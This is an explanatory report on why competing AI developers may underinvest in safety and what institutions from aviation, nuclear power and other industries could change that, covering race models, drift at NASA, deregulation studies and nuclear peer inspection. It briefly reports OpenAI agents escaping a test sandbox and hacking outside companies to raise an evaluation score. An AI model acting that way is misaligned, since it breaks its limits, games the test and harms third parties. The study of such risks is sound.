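# Institutional design for safety in competing AI companies: what aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries show

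## How can careful people in competing companies produce an unsafe result?

Safety institutions are the standing arrangements an industry uses to decide how much danger to accept and who can refuse it. They include inspections, reporting systems, liability law, and boards that answer to someone besides shareholders. The nuclear power and aviation industries built theirs over decades, often after an accident exposed a gap. Artificial intelligence has few so far, and the companies developing it compete hard with one another.

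The companies that matter most here are the frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and draft contracts, whereas older systems each did one job. In 2026 the leading American developers were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and Chinese developers were closing the gap. Few other companies can afford to join them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and expect the largest training runs to pass $1 billion by 2027 if costs keep growing as they have.

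Bengio and colleagues sort the feared harms into three groups. People may use a model maliciously, for example to carry out a cyberattack or get help with a biological weapon. A model may malfunction, and in the extreme case its operators may lose control of it. Widespread use may also gradually damage labour markets or people's ability to run their own lives. Some of these harms have already happened, while the worst remain uncertain. A case from July 2026 falls somewhere in between. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to try to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation.

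Many leaders of AI companies agree about the danger, at least in public. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with an exchange at the World Economic Forum that January. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies, including senior executives, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development (Fortune, 2026).

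Even when people intend to be careful, competition can make carelessness the better choice for each company, whatever the others do. People within a single company can also fail to notice how careless they have become.

### Two firms and one prize

In a hypothetical race, two firms compete for a prize worth 100, and each can be careful or rush. If both are careful, each wins half the time and the risk of an accident is 2%. If only one rushes, it wins 80% of the time and the risk rises to 10%. If both rush, each again wins half the time, but the risk rises to 20%. In an accident, each firm loses 100, whichever of them caused it, and society as a whole loses 10,000. A firm's payoff is its expected share of the prize minus its expected loss from an accident.

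| | Accident risk | Payoffs to the firms | Expected loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 2% | 48 each | 200 |
| One rushes | 10% | 70 to the firm that rushes, 10 to the other | 1,000 |
| Both rush | 20% | 30 each | 2,000 |

If its rival is careful, a firm gets 70 by rushing and 48 by being careful. If its rival rushes, the firm gets 30 by rushing and 10 by being careful. Rushing is better either way (game theorists say that it dominates), so both firms rush and get 30 each, although both would prefer the 48 they would get if both were careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither firm is greedy or misinformed, and society's expected loss goes up tenfold.

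The last column also shows a second problem, which is easily confused with the first. An accident costs society 10,000, but the two firms together bear only 200 of that. The rest is an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the one who made the decision. If the firms merged, the dilemma would disappear, because the merged company would have no competitor and would choose care. But it would still refuse to pay 10 for a further measure that cuts the risk from 2% to 1%, because that measure is worth only 2 to the company, even though it is worth 100 to society as a whole. Bengio and colleagues find both problems in AI, where many harms fall on third parties and a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious one.

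Whether the example fits real companies depends partly on how much speed a firm gains by rushing, because that determines the order of the payoffs. If a lone rusher won 55% of the time instead of 80%, it would get 45 against a careful rival, less than the 48 it had before rushing, and the dilemma would disappear. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues along similar lines that advocates of racing may overestimate what the winner gains, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. In the game described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and they adjusted to what their opponent had done before. Participants in an idealised game differ greatly from executives with shareholders, but the result suggests that caution depends on the rival's conduct as well as on a person's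 own willingness to take risks.

### A race with many teams

The best-known formal treatment of this problem is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models *n* teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The risk of disaster then depends only on the winner's safety level, because its AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

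A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. A team that shaves a sliver ε off its safety raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of watching a rival win is worth *s* × *e*. Against that, the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The teams stop cutting when gain and loss balance, at *s* = µ/(*en*). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero once µ reaches *en*. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the case where each team knows only its own capability and the case where every team knows everyone's. With µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

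| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams make the race more dangerous, and less enmity makes it safer. Neither is surprising. The effect of information is: the teams are safest when they know nothing. A team that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners, and a team that cannot see has less of one. (There are exceptions. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams gamble, and in a large field the winner is seldom weak. With µ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, five teams are slightly safer than two, at 4.0% against 4.7%.)

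Later work gives some support to the result on the number of competitors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

Several of the assumptions are hard to defend, though. One is that the winner takes everything, when real AI companies sell rival products side by side. Another is that safety only slows a team down, when customers may pay for a reliable product. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that competition need not reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the benefits of reliability can all change the outcome. A third assumption is that a team at full enmity considers losing the race as bad as a catastrophe, which is strange because its members would have to live through the catastrophe.

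The finding about information depends most on the assumption that each team chooses once, so no team can respond to another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Both face a shared risk of disaster whenever the leading firm gets ahead of that research. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing cannot last, because a disaster would end each firm's own profits. In between, either racing or restraint can last. Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain in this model, because the longer a firm can hide what it has built, the bigger the lead it can take before its rival reacts.

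The two-firm example can be extended to show why. Suppose the firms repeat the game for every new generation of models, and an accident is costly but leaves both in business. Each stays careful until it sees the other rush, then rushes in every later round. A firm that rushes first gains 22 in that round (70 instead of 48) and loses 18 in every later round (30 instead of 48). Both firms therefore stay careful if each values the next round at 55% or more of the present one. If a rush stays hidden for one additional round, the firm collects its 70 twice before the other responds, and the firms have to value the next round at about 74% of the present one to stay careful. Some firms that would stay careful if a rush were discovered after one round will therefore rush if discovery takes two.

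One change in the modelling reverses the effect of information, so the 2013 result doesn't justify secrecy between AI companies. More openness isn't a complete solution either. Fudenberg and Koh find in *Racing to Ruin* that when firms trust each other only moderately, quicker detection can at first make things worse, because each firm loses little by waiting to see whether the other stops first.

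Their distinction between competition and coordination also matters for what Hassabis and Amodei said, because "I would slow down if the others did" fits two different situations. In a prisoner's dilemma, a firm would rather both were careful than both rushed, but it will still rush if the other slows down, so a deal needs enforcement. In a coordination problem, the firm wants to slow down if its rival does, and it mostly needs assurance that the rival will. We cannot tell from public statements which situation the companies are in.

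### Drift inside one company

All of this assumes that a firm taking a 10% risk knows it is doing so. The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying a case in which, by her account, the people involved did not know.

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The rubber-like O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets had failed, letting hot gas burn through. NASA had been finding O-ring damage after shuttle flights for years. The presidential commission that investigated found schedule pressure, apparent rule-breaking and suppressed information, which suggested that managers had knowingly gambled. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared the decisions to keep flying to Russian roulette.

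Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, recalls starting from the same belief and choosing the Challenger case as an example of organisational misconduct. She closely studied the three most controversial alleged rule violations and found that all three actions complied with NASA's rules. For instance, the commission that investigated the accident had been angry that a manager kept "waiving" a formal constraint on launches. At NASA, a waiver was a signed document recording that engineers had done an extra review and allowed an exception. The phrase "acceptable risk", which had astonished Feynman when he saw it on the booster charts, also appeared on the charts for other shuttle parts.

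In the records of decisions from 1977 to 1985, she repeatedly found the same sequence. Engineers noticed damage, treated it as a possible danger, analysed it, and then reclassified it as an acceptable risk. When the shuttle came back, the decision became a precedent for accepting the next instance, which was sometimes worse. She called this the normalisation of deviance, meaning the gradual acceptance of a departure from a safety standard because no disaster has yet followed from it. The engineers who opposed the last launch had prepared the analyses behind the earlier approvals.

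Vaughan's own explanation has three parts. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) lists four mechanisms, drawn from her work and that of later writers, and this list is easier to apply to other industries.

The first is production pressure. Deadlines and budgets make every safety step look like an obstacle, until the person who wants to wait has to prove that going ahead is dangerous. One booster manager told Vaughan that he had spent far more time on parachutes than on O-rings. If a parachute failed, the booster sank and NASA lost expensive equipment, whereas eroded O-rings had no serious economic consequences.

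Past success also creates false assurance, because people treat the absence of an accident as evidence of safety. Even if each flight had a one in twenty-five chance of disaster, a run of twenty flights would be free of disaster about 44% of the time.

The third is structural secrecy. Division of labour and layers of reporting reduce the information that reaches the top, even when nobody is hiding anything. NASA's pre-flight reviews began at the lowest level with thick packages of charts and day-long arguments. By the time a problem reached the top level, it was covered in two pages and ten minutes.

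Last, independent oversight weakens. Regulators come to rely on the organisation they oversee, as the US aviation regulator did when Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis for the 737 MAX. NASA's outside safety regulators were independent, but they inspected infrequently, and they heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers had already judged it serious.

The rival explanation, which Vaughan calls the amoral calculator, is that managers know the danger, weigh it against the schedule and go ahead. The evidence against it at NASA is strong, because it comes from a very large archive and Vaughan had expected to find the opposite. She also explains how the commission went wrong. It took testimony from only seven of the fifteen working engineers who had joined the discussion on the eve of the launch, and all seven had opposed the launch. Her account has critics, including Roger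 Boisjoly, the contractor engineer who objected most vigorously to the launch. He read her draft and told her, "You make us sound like puppets." He has a point, because an explanation that attributes everything to structure leaves little room for the person who did see the danger. But a later accident counts in her favour. Vaughan warned in 1996 that replacing the people at NASA would not prevent another accident, and when the shuttle *Columbia* disintegrated on its return to Earth in 2003, she found the same causes at work.

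The two explanations call for different remedies. The firms in the two-firm example weigh risks against gains, so a larger penalty for accidents will make them more careful. The penalty won't change a firm that has drifted, because that firm sincerely believes its risk is 2% when it is 10%, so it considers itself careful and sees no reason to change.

Barkett and colleagues argue that all four mechanisms are at work in AI companies. Rivalry between companies, and between the United States and China, creates production pressure. They say companies gain false assurance by treating a passed evaluation and an uneventful release as proof that both the model and the evaluation were sound. Safety staff, product staff and executives work with different information, and several safety researchers have left and said publicly that their companies put products ahead of safety. The companies also oversee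 themselves for the most part, writing, running and enforcing their own tests, and the expertise to check them builds up inside the companies too.

This reading is plausible, but Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence proves little. They chose three disasters, *Challenger*, the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX crashes, because investigators had documented them thoroughly. Organisations that drift without an accident, or drift and then correct themselves, rarely receive such scrutiny, so these cases can show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. The present-day evidence is also ambiguous, because a company that rewrites its safety policy may be drifting or learning. Barkett and colleagues suggest checking whether such revisions follow new safety findings or competitors' moves, but nobody has yet done this at any scale. They also concede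 that AI companies know far more about these hazards than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage, though they doubt that this knowledge is enough.

Even a company that notices the danger may struggle to act on it. *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard* (2023), a forum post about AI companies that plan to go fast now and pause later, describes the practical obstacles. The warning signs are likely to be subtle and inconvenient. A manager who calls a halt has to direct idle staff, and staff who fear for their jobs will resist. Researchers who disagree with the pause can resign and continue the same work at a rival, so competition makes the pause harder to keep.

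### What an institution has to change

The bad outcome in the two-firm example results from what each firm stands to gain or lose, what each can see, and each deciding for itself. An arrangement that changes none of these will not change the result, however sincere the people in it are.

The most direct approach is to change the payoffs. If an accident cost each firm more than 375 instead of 100, each would do better by being careful than by rushing, whatever its rival did. Liability law is one way to raise that cost. Customers could have the same effect by refusing to buy from a careless firm, as could rivals by shutting it out of something it needs.

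Competition between companies and drift within a company require different information. Rivals can restrain themselves only if each can see what the other is doing soon enough to respond. To counter drift, a company has to learn its own true risk, which usually means getting what an engineer knows to someone who can act on it, or bringing in an outsider who has not grown used to the damage.

The remaining option is to give the decision to someone who would count the harm to society, such as a safety officer with the power to stop a release, a board with a duty to the public, or a government agency. A firm that stops being careful while its rival stays careful gains 22 but adds 800 to society's expected loss, and anyone who counted the 800 would refuse to do it. The employees who signed the July 2026 statement were asking for something like this, because they had concluded that no company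 could slow down alone. But whoever holds the power still has to know what is going on. At NASA, the people at the top of the review had the authority to stop a flight, but only ten minutes to find out why they should.

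## Does competition make dangerous industries less safe?

In the two-firm race, both firms rush because neither gains from being careful. Economic deregulation in the United States unintentionally created some useful tests of whether real companies behave this way. From the late 1970s, the country stopped setting prices for airlines and railways, and later for much of its electricity generation. The safety rules stayed in force, so the main change was how much a company stood to gain or lose by its own decisions.

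### Reactors in the market

Most American reactors used to belong to utilities whose regulators set prices to cover costs. Around 2000, utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent producers, who had to sell power at wholesale market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would ignore safety.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested that fear with a method called difference-in-differences, which takes the change in safety at the reactors that changed hands and subtracts the change at the others over the same years. If yearly malfunctions fell from 10 to 6 in the first group and from 10 to 8 in the second, the estimated effect of the sales would be a fall of 2. This estimate is reliable only if safety would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the sales. Hausman also adjusted for differences in the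 plants' technology and size.

Hausman measured fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, workers' exposure to radiation, and "initiating events", which are unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction. All four fell at the sold reactors relative to the rest. Such events are rare, so the estimates are noisy, and Hausman claims only that the sold plants' record was, "if anything, better". Even that is surprising, because the sold reactors' electricity output rose by about 10 percentage points after the sales, and a plant that runs more has more chances to go wrong.

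Her explanation is that an unsafe reactor loses money. Take a hypothetical reactor that produces 1,000 megawatts, sells each megawatt-hour for $50, and avoids $20 in costs for each one it doesn't produce. In a one-day outage, it loses 24,000 megawatt-hours of output and $720,000 in profit, not counting repairs. In a month-long outage, it loses about $22 million. Real margins were large in those years because reactors cost much less to run than the fossil-fuel plants they competed with. A utility that could recover its costs through regulated prices had less to lose from an outage, and so less reason to improve its maintenance.

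The same $720,000 a day could also give an owner a reason to keep running a reactor that may be unsafe. Hausman accepts that her explanation relies on a strong regulator that can shut an unsafe plant, and says the result might not hold under weaker rules. It also might not hold at a plant close to retirement, whose owner has few future profits to protect. None of her measures counts meltdowns, so she has to assume that plants with fewer fires and malfunctions also have a lower risk of catastrophe.

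Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis for initiating events after correcting what they saw as errors of data and method. The effect became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009 or used only data from before 2008. Hausman published a reply, but a benefit that depends on two years is weak support for an incentive that should have operated in all of them. A safer conclusion is that selling the reactors did no visible harm, which still counts against the view that competition always erodes safety.

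### Airlines short of money

The evidence from airlines is less reassuring, because less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compared the yearly accidents of 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 with each airline's operating margin (profit before interest and tax, as a share of sales) in the previous year. Using the previous year's margin meant that the cost of a crash could not explain the low profit. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For an airline with the average record of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

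This estimate is imprecise, with a standard error more than half its size. It became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, which counts against the explanation that some managers are good at both profit and safety. The link seemed strongest among smaller carriers. She found no clear effect on accidents for the largest carriers, perhaps because they could raise money more easily or because the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) watched them more closely.

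In a later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University found that airlines were safest when their finances were much better or much worse than in the recent past. According to BYU, each 10% deviation from an airline's profit goal, in either direction, went with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. On this account, the riskiest airlines were those close to their target, where a small saving could decide whether they reached it. Madsen doubted that anyone consciously cuts safety spending to reach a target, so the pattern sounds more like Vaughan's drift than a gamble.

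Neither result shows that deregulation itself made flying more dangerous. Rose found no rise in accident risk after 1978, when Congress began to deregulate fares and routes. *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States* (Savage, 1999) reached the same conclusion with data up to 1996, but also reported that safety had improved more slowly. Accidents per departure on the larger airlines fell by 8.2% a year in the 1970s but by only 2.1% a year in the 1980s. They then levelled off, well above the level they would have reached if the trend of 1960 to 1978 had continued. Deaths per passenger mile kept falling for longer, partly because flights became longer and most crashes happen near take-off or landing.

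Savage attributes the stall to a lack of new technology, since airlines in 1996 were flying much the same jets under much the same air traffic control as in 1980. That is plausible, though nobody can observe what airlines would have bought if they had stayed regulated. He estimates that deregulation caused 9 to 12 additional aviation deaths a year, while saving 200 to 300 lives by drawing people away from driving, which is far more dangerous than flying.

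### Ten years of savings at Millstone

The threat of a shutdown did not keep Northeast Utilities careful at Millstone, in Connecticut, where it ran three reactors, contrary to what Hausman's argument would predict. The company adopted a low-cost strategy in the mid-1980s, well before the sales that Hausman studied. MacAvoy and Rosenthal, in *The Strategic Destruction of Northeast Utilities* (2001), describe how managers kept to it for a decade despite resistance from employees, regulators and the public. The company saved money, but the risk grew that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, would declare the plants unsafe.

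In January 1996 the commission put all three reactors on its watch list. Unit 2 shut down in February and unit 3 in March, and in July the commission ruled that the station could not restart without its permission. Bringing the plants and their design records back into agreement was only one part of the recovery, but it took 300 people at each of two reactors two years and cost more than $500 million, according to the trade journal NEI Magazine. Northeast never reopened unit 1 and later auctioned off its power stations.

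The company as a whole had strong reason to avoid this, but the people making the decisions had less. MacAvoy and Rosenthal argue that the loss would fall on shareholders, customers and the public, and least on management, and that the board did nothing to restrain the strategy. In a later book they also ask whether tying executive pay to cost containment encouraged the risk. The savings appeared in each year's accounts for ten years before the shutdown.

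Bruce Kenyon, the executive whom Northeast hired in 1996 to repair its nuclear business, disagreed about the cause. He said that Millstone's resources "were not out of line with the rest of industry" and blamed ineffective leadership and inefficient procedures. Kenyon saw the plants from the inside, so his account is a reason not to blame stinginess alone. But it still counts against the idea that a large enough future loss will make a company careful, because the leaders he blamed faced such a loss and did not act on it.

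### Who pays, and how soon

American railways became safer in some respects and less safe in others after deregulation. *Effects of Deregulation on Safety* (2001), prepared for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reports that the railways increased their annual capital spending on track maintenance fivefold and halved their workforce. Safety improved in many respects, especially those related to track condition, but federal investigators named inadequate staffing and fatigue as contributing factors in major accidents.

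Privatisation of British nuclear power had a similar effect. Managers paid closer attention to the reliability of their equipment, but they also cut so many staff that safety regulators worried about lost institutional memory and too much reliance on contractors. The study concluded that safety and competition were most compatible where safety also raised productivity. Railways, for example, have a commercial reason to fix bad track and broken equipment because these interrupt business at once. They have less reason to rest an exhausted crew, which may work for years without a serious accident.

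In the two-firm example, an accident costs each firm 100, but it may never happen. Suppose rushing also causes ordinary breakdowns, which cost the firm that rushes 25 every round. Against a careful rival, a firm would then get 45 from rushing instead of 70, less than the 48 it would get from being careful. Against a rival that rushes, it would get 5 from rushing and 10 from being careful. Both firms would choose care, although the penalty for an accident had not changed.

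The 25 has this effect because it falls promptly on the firm that rushed. It protects the public only if the shortcuts that cause breakdowns are also the ones that cause disasters. Competition therefore tends to improve safety where unsafe operation quickly costs the operator money, and to reduce it where the losses are rare, delayed or borne by someone else. A shortage of money makes the second case worse, because a company that may not survive the year has little reason to worry about an accident five years away.

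A strong regulator can move an industry from the second case towards the first by closing a plant before an accident rather than after it, but it needs enough staff to do so. The FAA lost staff and budget around the time of airline deregulation, and later found that it had too few people for the additional work. Britain's nuclear inspectorate, by contrast, hired a modest number of staff in advance.

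### Which side AI falls on

AI companies have a commercial reason to prevent some failures. If a coding assistant deletes a customer's files, the customer will notice that day and can switch to a rival, so competition should make models more reliable in ways that customers can see. Customers are less likely to see the harms that most worry Bengio and colleagues. A model may help someone plan a biological attack months after release, and the victims will probably not be customers. The companies that OpenAI's agents hacked in July 2026 were also outsiders.

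An unsafe reactor also loses income when it is shut down, whereas an AI company delays its income by testing a finished model for safety, and a rival may use the delay to release first. Unless a regulator or court can penalize it promptly, a company that skips the test may lose nothing for years. For the most serious harms, AI development therefore looks more like Millstone than like the reactors Hausman studied.

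That is a prediction about incentives, and there is less evidence about what companies have actually done. The firmest figures concern outside evaluators, whom developers invite to test a model for dangerous abilities. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), citing Anthropic's own publications, reports that these evaluators had one week each with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In three weeks or less, evaluators can find obvious weaknesses but usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. Longer access may delay the release, and the developer may change the model so much in the meantime that the evaluators have tested the wrong version. These figures show that testing was short, but not that it had become shorter.

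The main evidence that competition shortens safety testing at AI companies is testimony. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. The story relied on eight people familiar with the matter (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* says that testing took six months for GPT-4 in 2023 and days for newer models, and quotes a current tester as saying, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less". Eight sources are much better than one, but the many articles that repeated the story add no new evidence. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, says that safety teams have had only hours or days to consider results before some releases, but it also relies on press reports.

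Testimony from 2026 is gloomier but less specific. Industry insiders told Mills (*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, 2026) that the race might be impossible to reconcile with safety. The researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning told Gioino (*We can't trust them completely*, 2026) that companies had often not deployed safeguards on models they were using internally. A test just before release comes too late to prevent harm from a model that staff are already using. In November, Parekh (*AI*, 2026) relayed an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. The report is evidence of what staff fear, but it is little evidence of how long anyone tested.

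Even if testing time did fall, competition may not be the whole reason. Automated tests can do in days what once took weeks, and a small update may need less checking than an entirely new model. Competition also doesn't decide everything, since OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026. Hausman could separate the effect of the market from other changes because half of the reactors remained outside it and the regulator's records covered both halves. AI has no such comparison group because every frontier developer competes.

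Better records would still help. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks each developer to state how long its safety teams had to consider test results before release, and gives full credit only if the answer includes an approximate figure, such as a number of days. With a few years of these figures, researchers could at least check whether safety teams get less time when a rival is about to release.

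## How did American nuclear operators come to inspect one another?

A serious accident at Millstone would have hurt every American utility that owned a reactor, even the careful ones. The utilities had learned this in 1979, when an accident at one plant put all of them at risk. In response, they set up a body through which they still inspect one another.

### Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained out of one of its two reactors. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. According to *Learning by Accident* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996), the accident released radiation outside the plant and cost billions of dollars in losses, clean-up and litigation. Eighteen months earlier, a valve of the same kind had stuck open at the Davis-Besse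 plant in Ohio. The operators made much the same mistake, though without lasting harm. No warning about that incident had reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician, to investigate the accident at Three Mile Island. The Kemeny Commission criticised the operators' training and the design of the control room, but considered attitudes the more fundamental problem. It warned that a company could meet every government regulation and still be unsafe. It wanted stricter official standards and an industry that would also "set and police its own standards of excellence".

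### How a peer evaluation works

Two months later, in December 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit company. By the end of 1980, every American utility that was running or building a nuclear plant had joined. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter from the US Oil Spill Commission's inquiry into the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* blowout, gives the fullest outside description of how INPO works. Most of INPO's money comes from its members' dues, which depend on how many reactors each member owns. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, a little under $1 million for each of the country's 104 reactors.

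The companies that INPO inspects also govern it. In 2007 its board consisted of twelve chief executives and two presidents of member utilities, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). An advisory council, drawn mainly from outside the industry, can comment but does not make decisions. INPO does not lobby. It matches industry salaries, so it can hire former reactor operators whom government agencies often cannot afford.

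INPO's main work is peer evaluation, in which experienced staff from other operators inspect a company's plant. INPO evaluates each site about every two years. A team has about 20 members. A third are permanent INPO inspectors, a third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that one inspection. They spend two weeks studying data the plant has sent, two weeks on site, and another week or two writing up their findings and going over them with INPO's president.

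On site, the team examines maintenance, engineering and radiation protection, watches control-room crews in simulator exercises, and judges whether staff question what they see. INPO discourages box-ticking, and its standards often exceed legal requirements, so a plant that has broken no rule may still get a list of "areas for improvement". The plant must respond with a plan, and the next team checks whether the plan worked. INPO posts useful lessons on a private website without naming the plant, and the visiting operators take ideas back to their own plants.

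Inspection by outsiders is one remedy for the drift that Vaughan found at NASA. Two years is a long gap between inspections, and INPO now also monitors plants continuously. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, an INPO executive, describes a system that lets a company compare each of its reactors with the rest of the industry.

### A grade, read out to rivals

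After an evaluation, INPO grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5 and tells its chief executive the grade in private. Around 2010, about 40% of sites had a 1, 40 to 50% had a 2, and 10 to 15% had a 3 or a 4. A 5 means the margin of safety has shrunk substantially, and it triggers a shutdown. At that time, no site had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

At a yearly conference, INPO's president gathers the chief executives without their staff and reads out the grade of every site. An executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain it on the spot. One chief executive described the result as "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer". At the conference dinner, INPO congratulates only the plants that got a 1.

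INPO's grades go directly to a utility's top executives, whereas at NASA, bad news came to seem less serious as it moved up the hierarchy. Michael Morris, then chairman of the utility American Electric Power, told Claims Journal in 2010 that he always knew what was happening at his company's two reactors, but knew less about two of its coal-fired units.

INPO cannot fine anyone, but its ratings affect what a plant pays for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the industry's mutual insurer, covers damage at the plant, decontamination and interruptions to power. Harm to the public is covered separately under the federal Price-Anderson Act. NEIL's staff may read the ratings at INPO's office, and sites with top ratings pay lower premiums. NEIL also requires a reactor's licence holder to belong to INPO or show that it has equivalent oversight. When the Oil Spill Commission wrote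 its report, no utility had ever left INPO, and the commission expected NEIL's board to consider cancelling the cover of any that did. A utility that lost its cover would struggle to replace it, because NEIL insures essentially all the property of American nuclear utilities, according to the credit rating agency AM Best.

A plant that falls behind gets help first. INPO follows its repairs more closely, and other utilities may lend it experts. If the company does not respond, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the company's chief executive, then to its board of directors. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership, though as of 2007 it had never needed to.

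### Hostages of each other

The companies accepted all this because an accident at any plant could turn the public against nuclear power and close every other plant. As Michael Morris said, "The industry knows we sink or swim together." In *Hostages of Each Other*, the first in-depth account of the change, Rees writes that each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself" before 1979. Afterwards each could see that its future depended on the least careful member of the industry.

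A shared fate does not by itself make companies careful. The firms in the two-firm race shared one, and both still rushed. Each had reason to worry about the other's conduct but could not see or change it. Peer evaluation lets companies see one another's conduct, and the grades put some pressure on them to change.

The pressure could be mild because most utilities did not take each other's customers. Suppose two utilities each earn 50 in their own region, and either can save 12 by cutting corners. The accident risks and the loss of 100 to each company are the same as in the race.

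| | Accident risk | Payoffs to the utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 2% | 48 each |
| One cuts corners | 10% | 52 to the one that does, 40 to the other |
| Both cut corners | 20% | 42 each |

Each utility still does better by cutting corners, whatever the other does, so both do it and end up with 42 instead of 48. But the gain from cutting corners is small. If a bad grade lowers a company's payoff by 5, through higher premiums or its chief executive's embarrassment, taking care becomes the better choice whatever the other does. In the race for a single prize, the penalty would have to be more than 22 to have the same effect.

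James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists four conditions that set nuclear power apart from other industries: weak competition, a single accident that transformed the industry, nearly identical technology, and no trade secrets to protect. Competition grew later, with the reactor sales that Hausman studied. INPO says its members agreed to go on sharing safety information while keeping their costs and power-marketing data private. So peer evaluation can survive some competition, at least among companies that have already practiced it for twenty years.

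### The regulator behind INPO

INPO's best-known success depended on the government. From December 1984, its inspectors reported serious safety problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO pressed the owner, Philadelphia Electric, with more inspections, meetings and letters, but the company's response did not satisfy it. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plant to shut down. When Philadelphia Electric submitted a plan to restart it, a panel convened by INPO condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

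The industry learned from Peach Bottom that INPO had clout, as the Oil Spill Commission says, but INPO had been complaining for more than two years before the government closed the plant. Its criticism carried more weight after the closure because Philadelphia Electric needed the NRC's permission to restart the reactors. INPO also notifies the NRC when it finds serious problems at a plant, so a company that defies its peers can expect to hear from the government.

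Electric utilities behaved differently where no regulator backed their self-policing. Burning coal leaves toxic ash, and after political opposition blocked government rules for it, the utilities relied on a voluntary plan. In 2008 a coal ash dam in eastern Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons. The site belonged to the Tennessee Valley Authority, which also ran reactors and was a member of INPO. The comparison with nuclear power is imperfect, because an ash spill was unlikely to close every coal plant in the country, so the utilities had less reason to police each other. But the Oil Spill Commission found the same weakness in banking. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman ended the programme in 2008, during the financial crisis, calling it "fundamentally flawed".

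### Did it make reactors safer?

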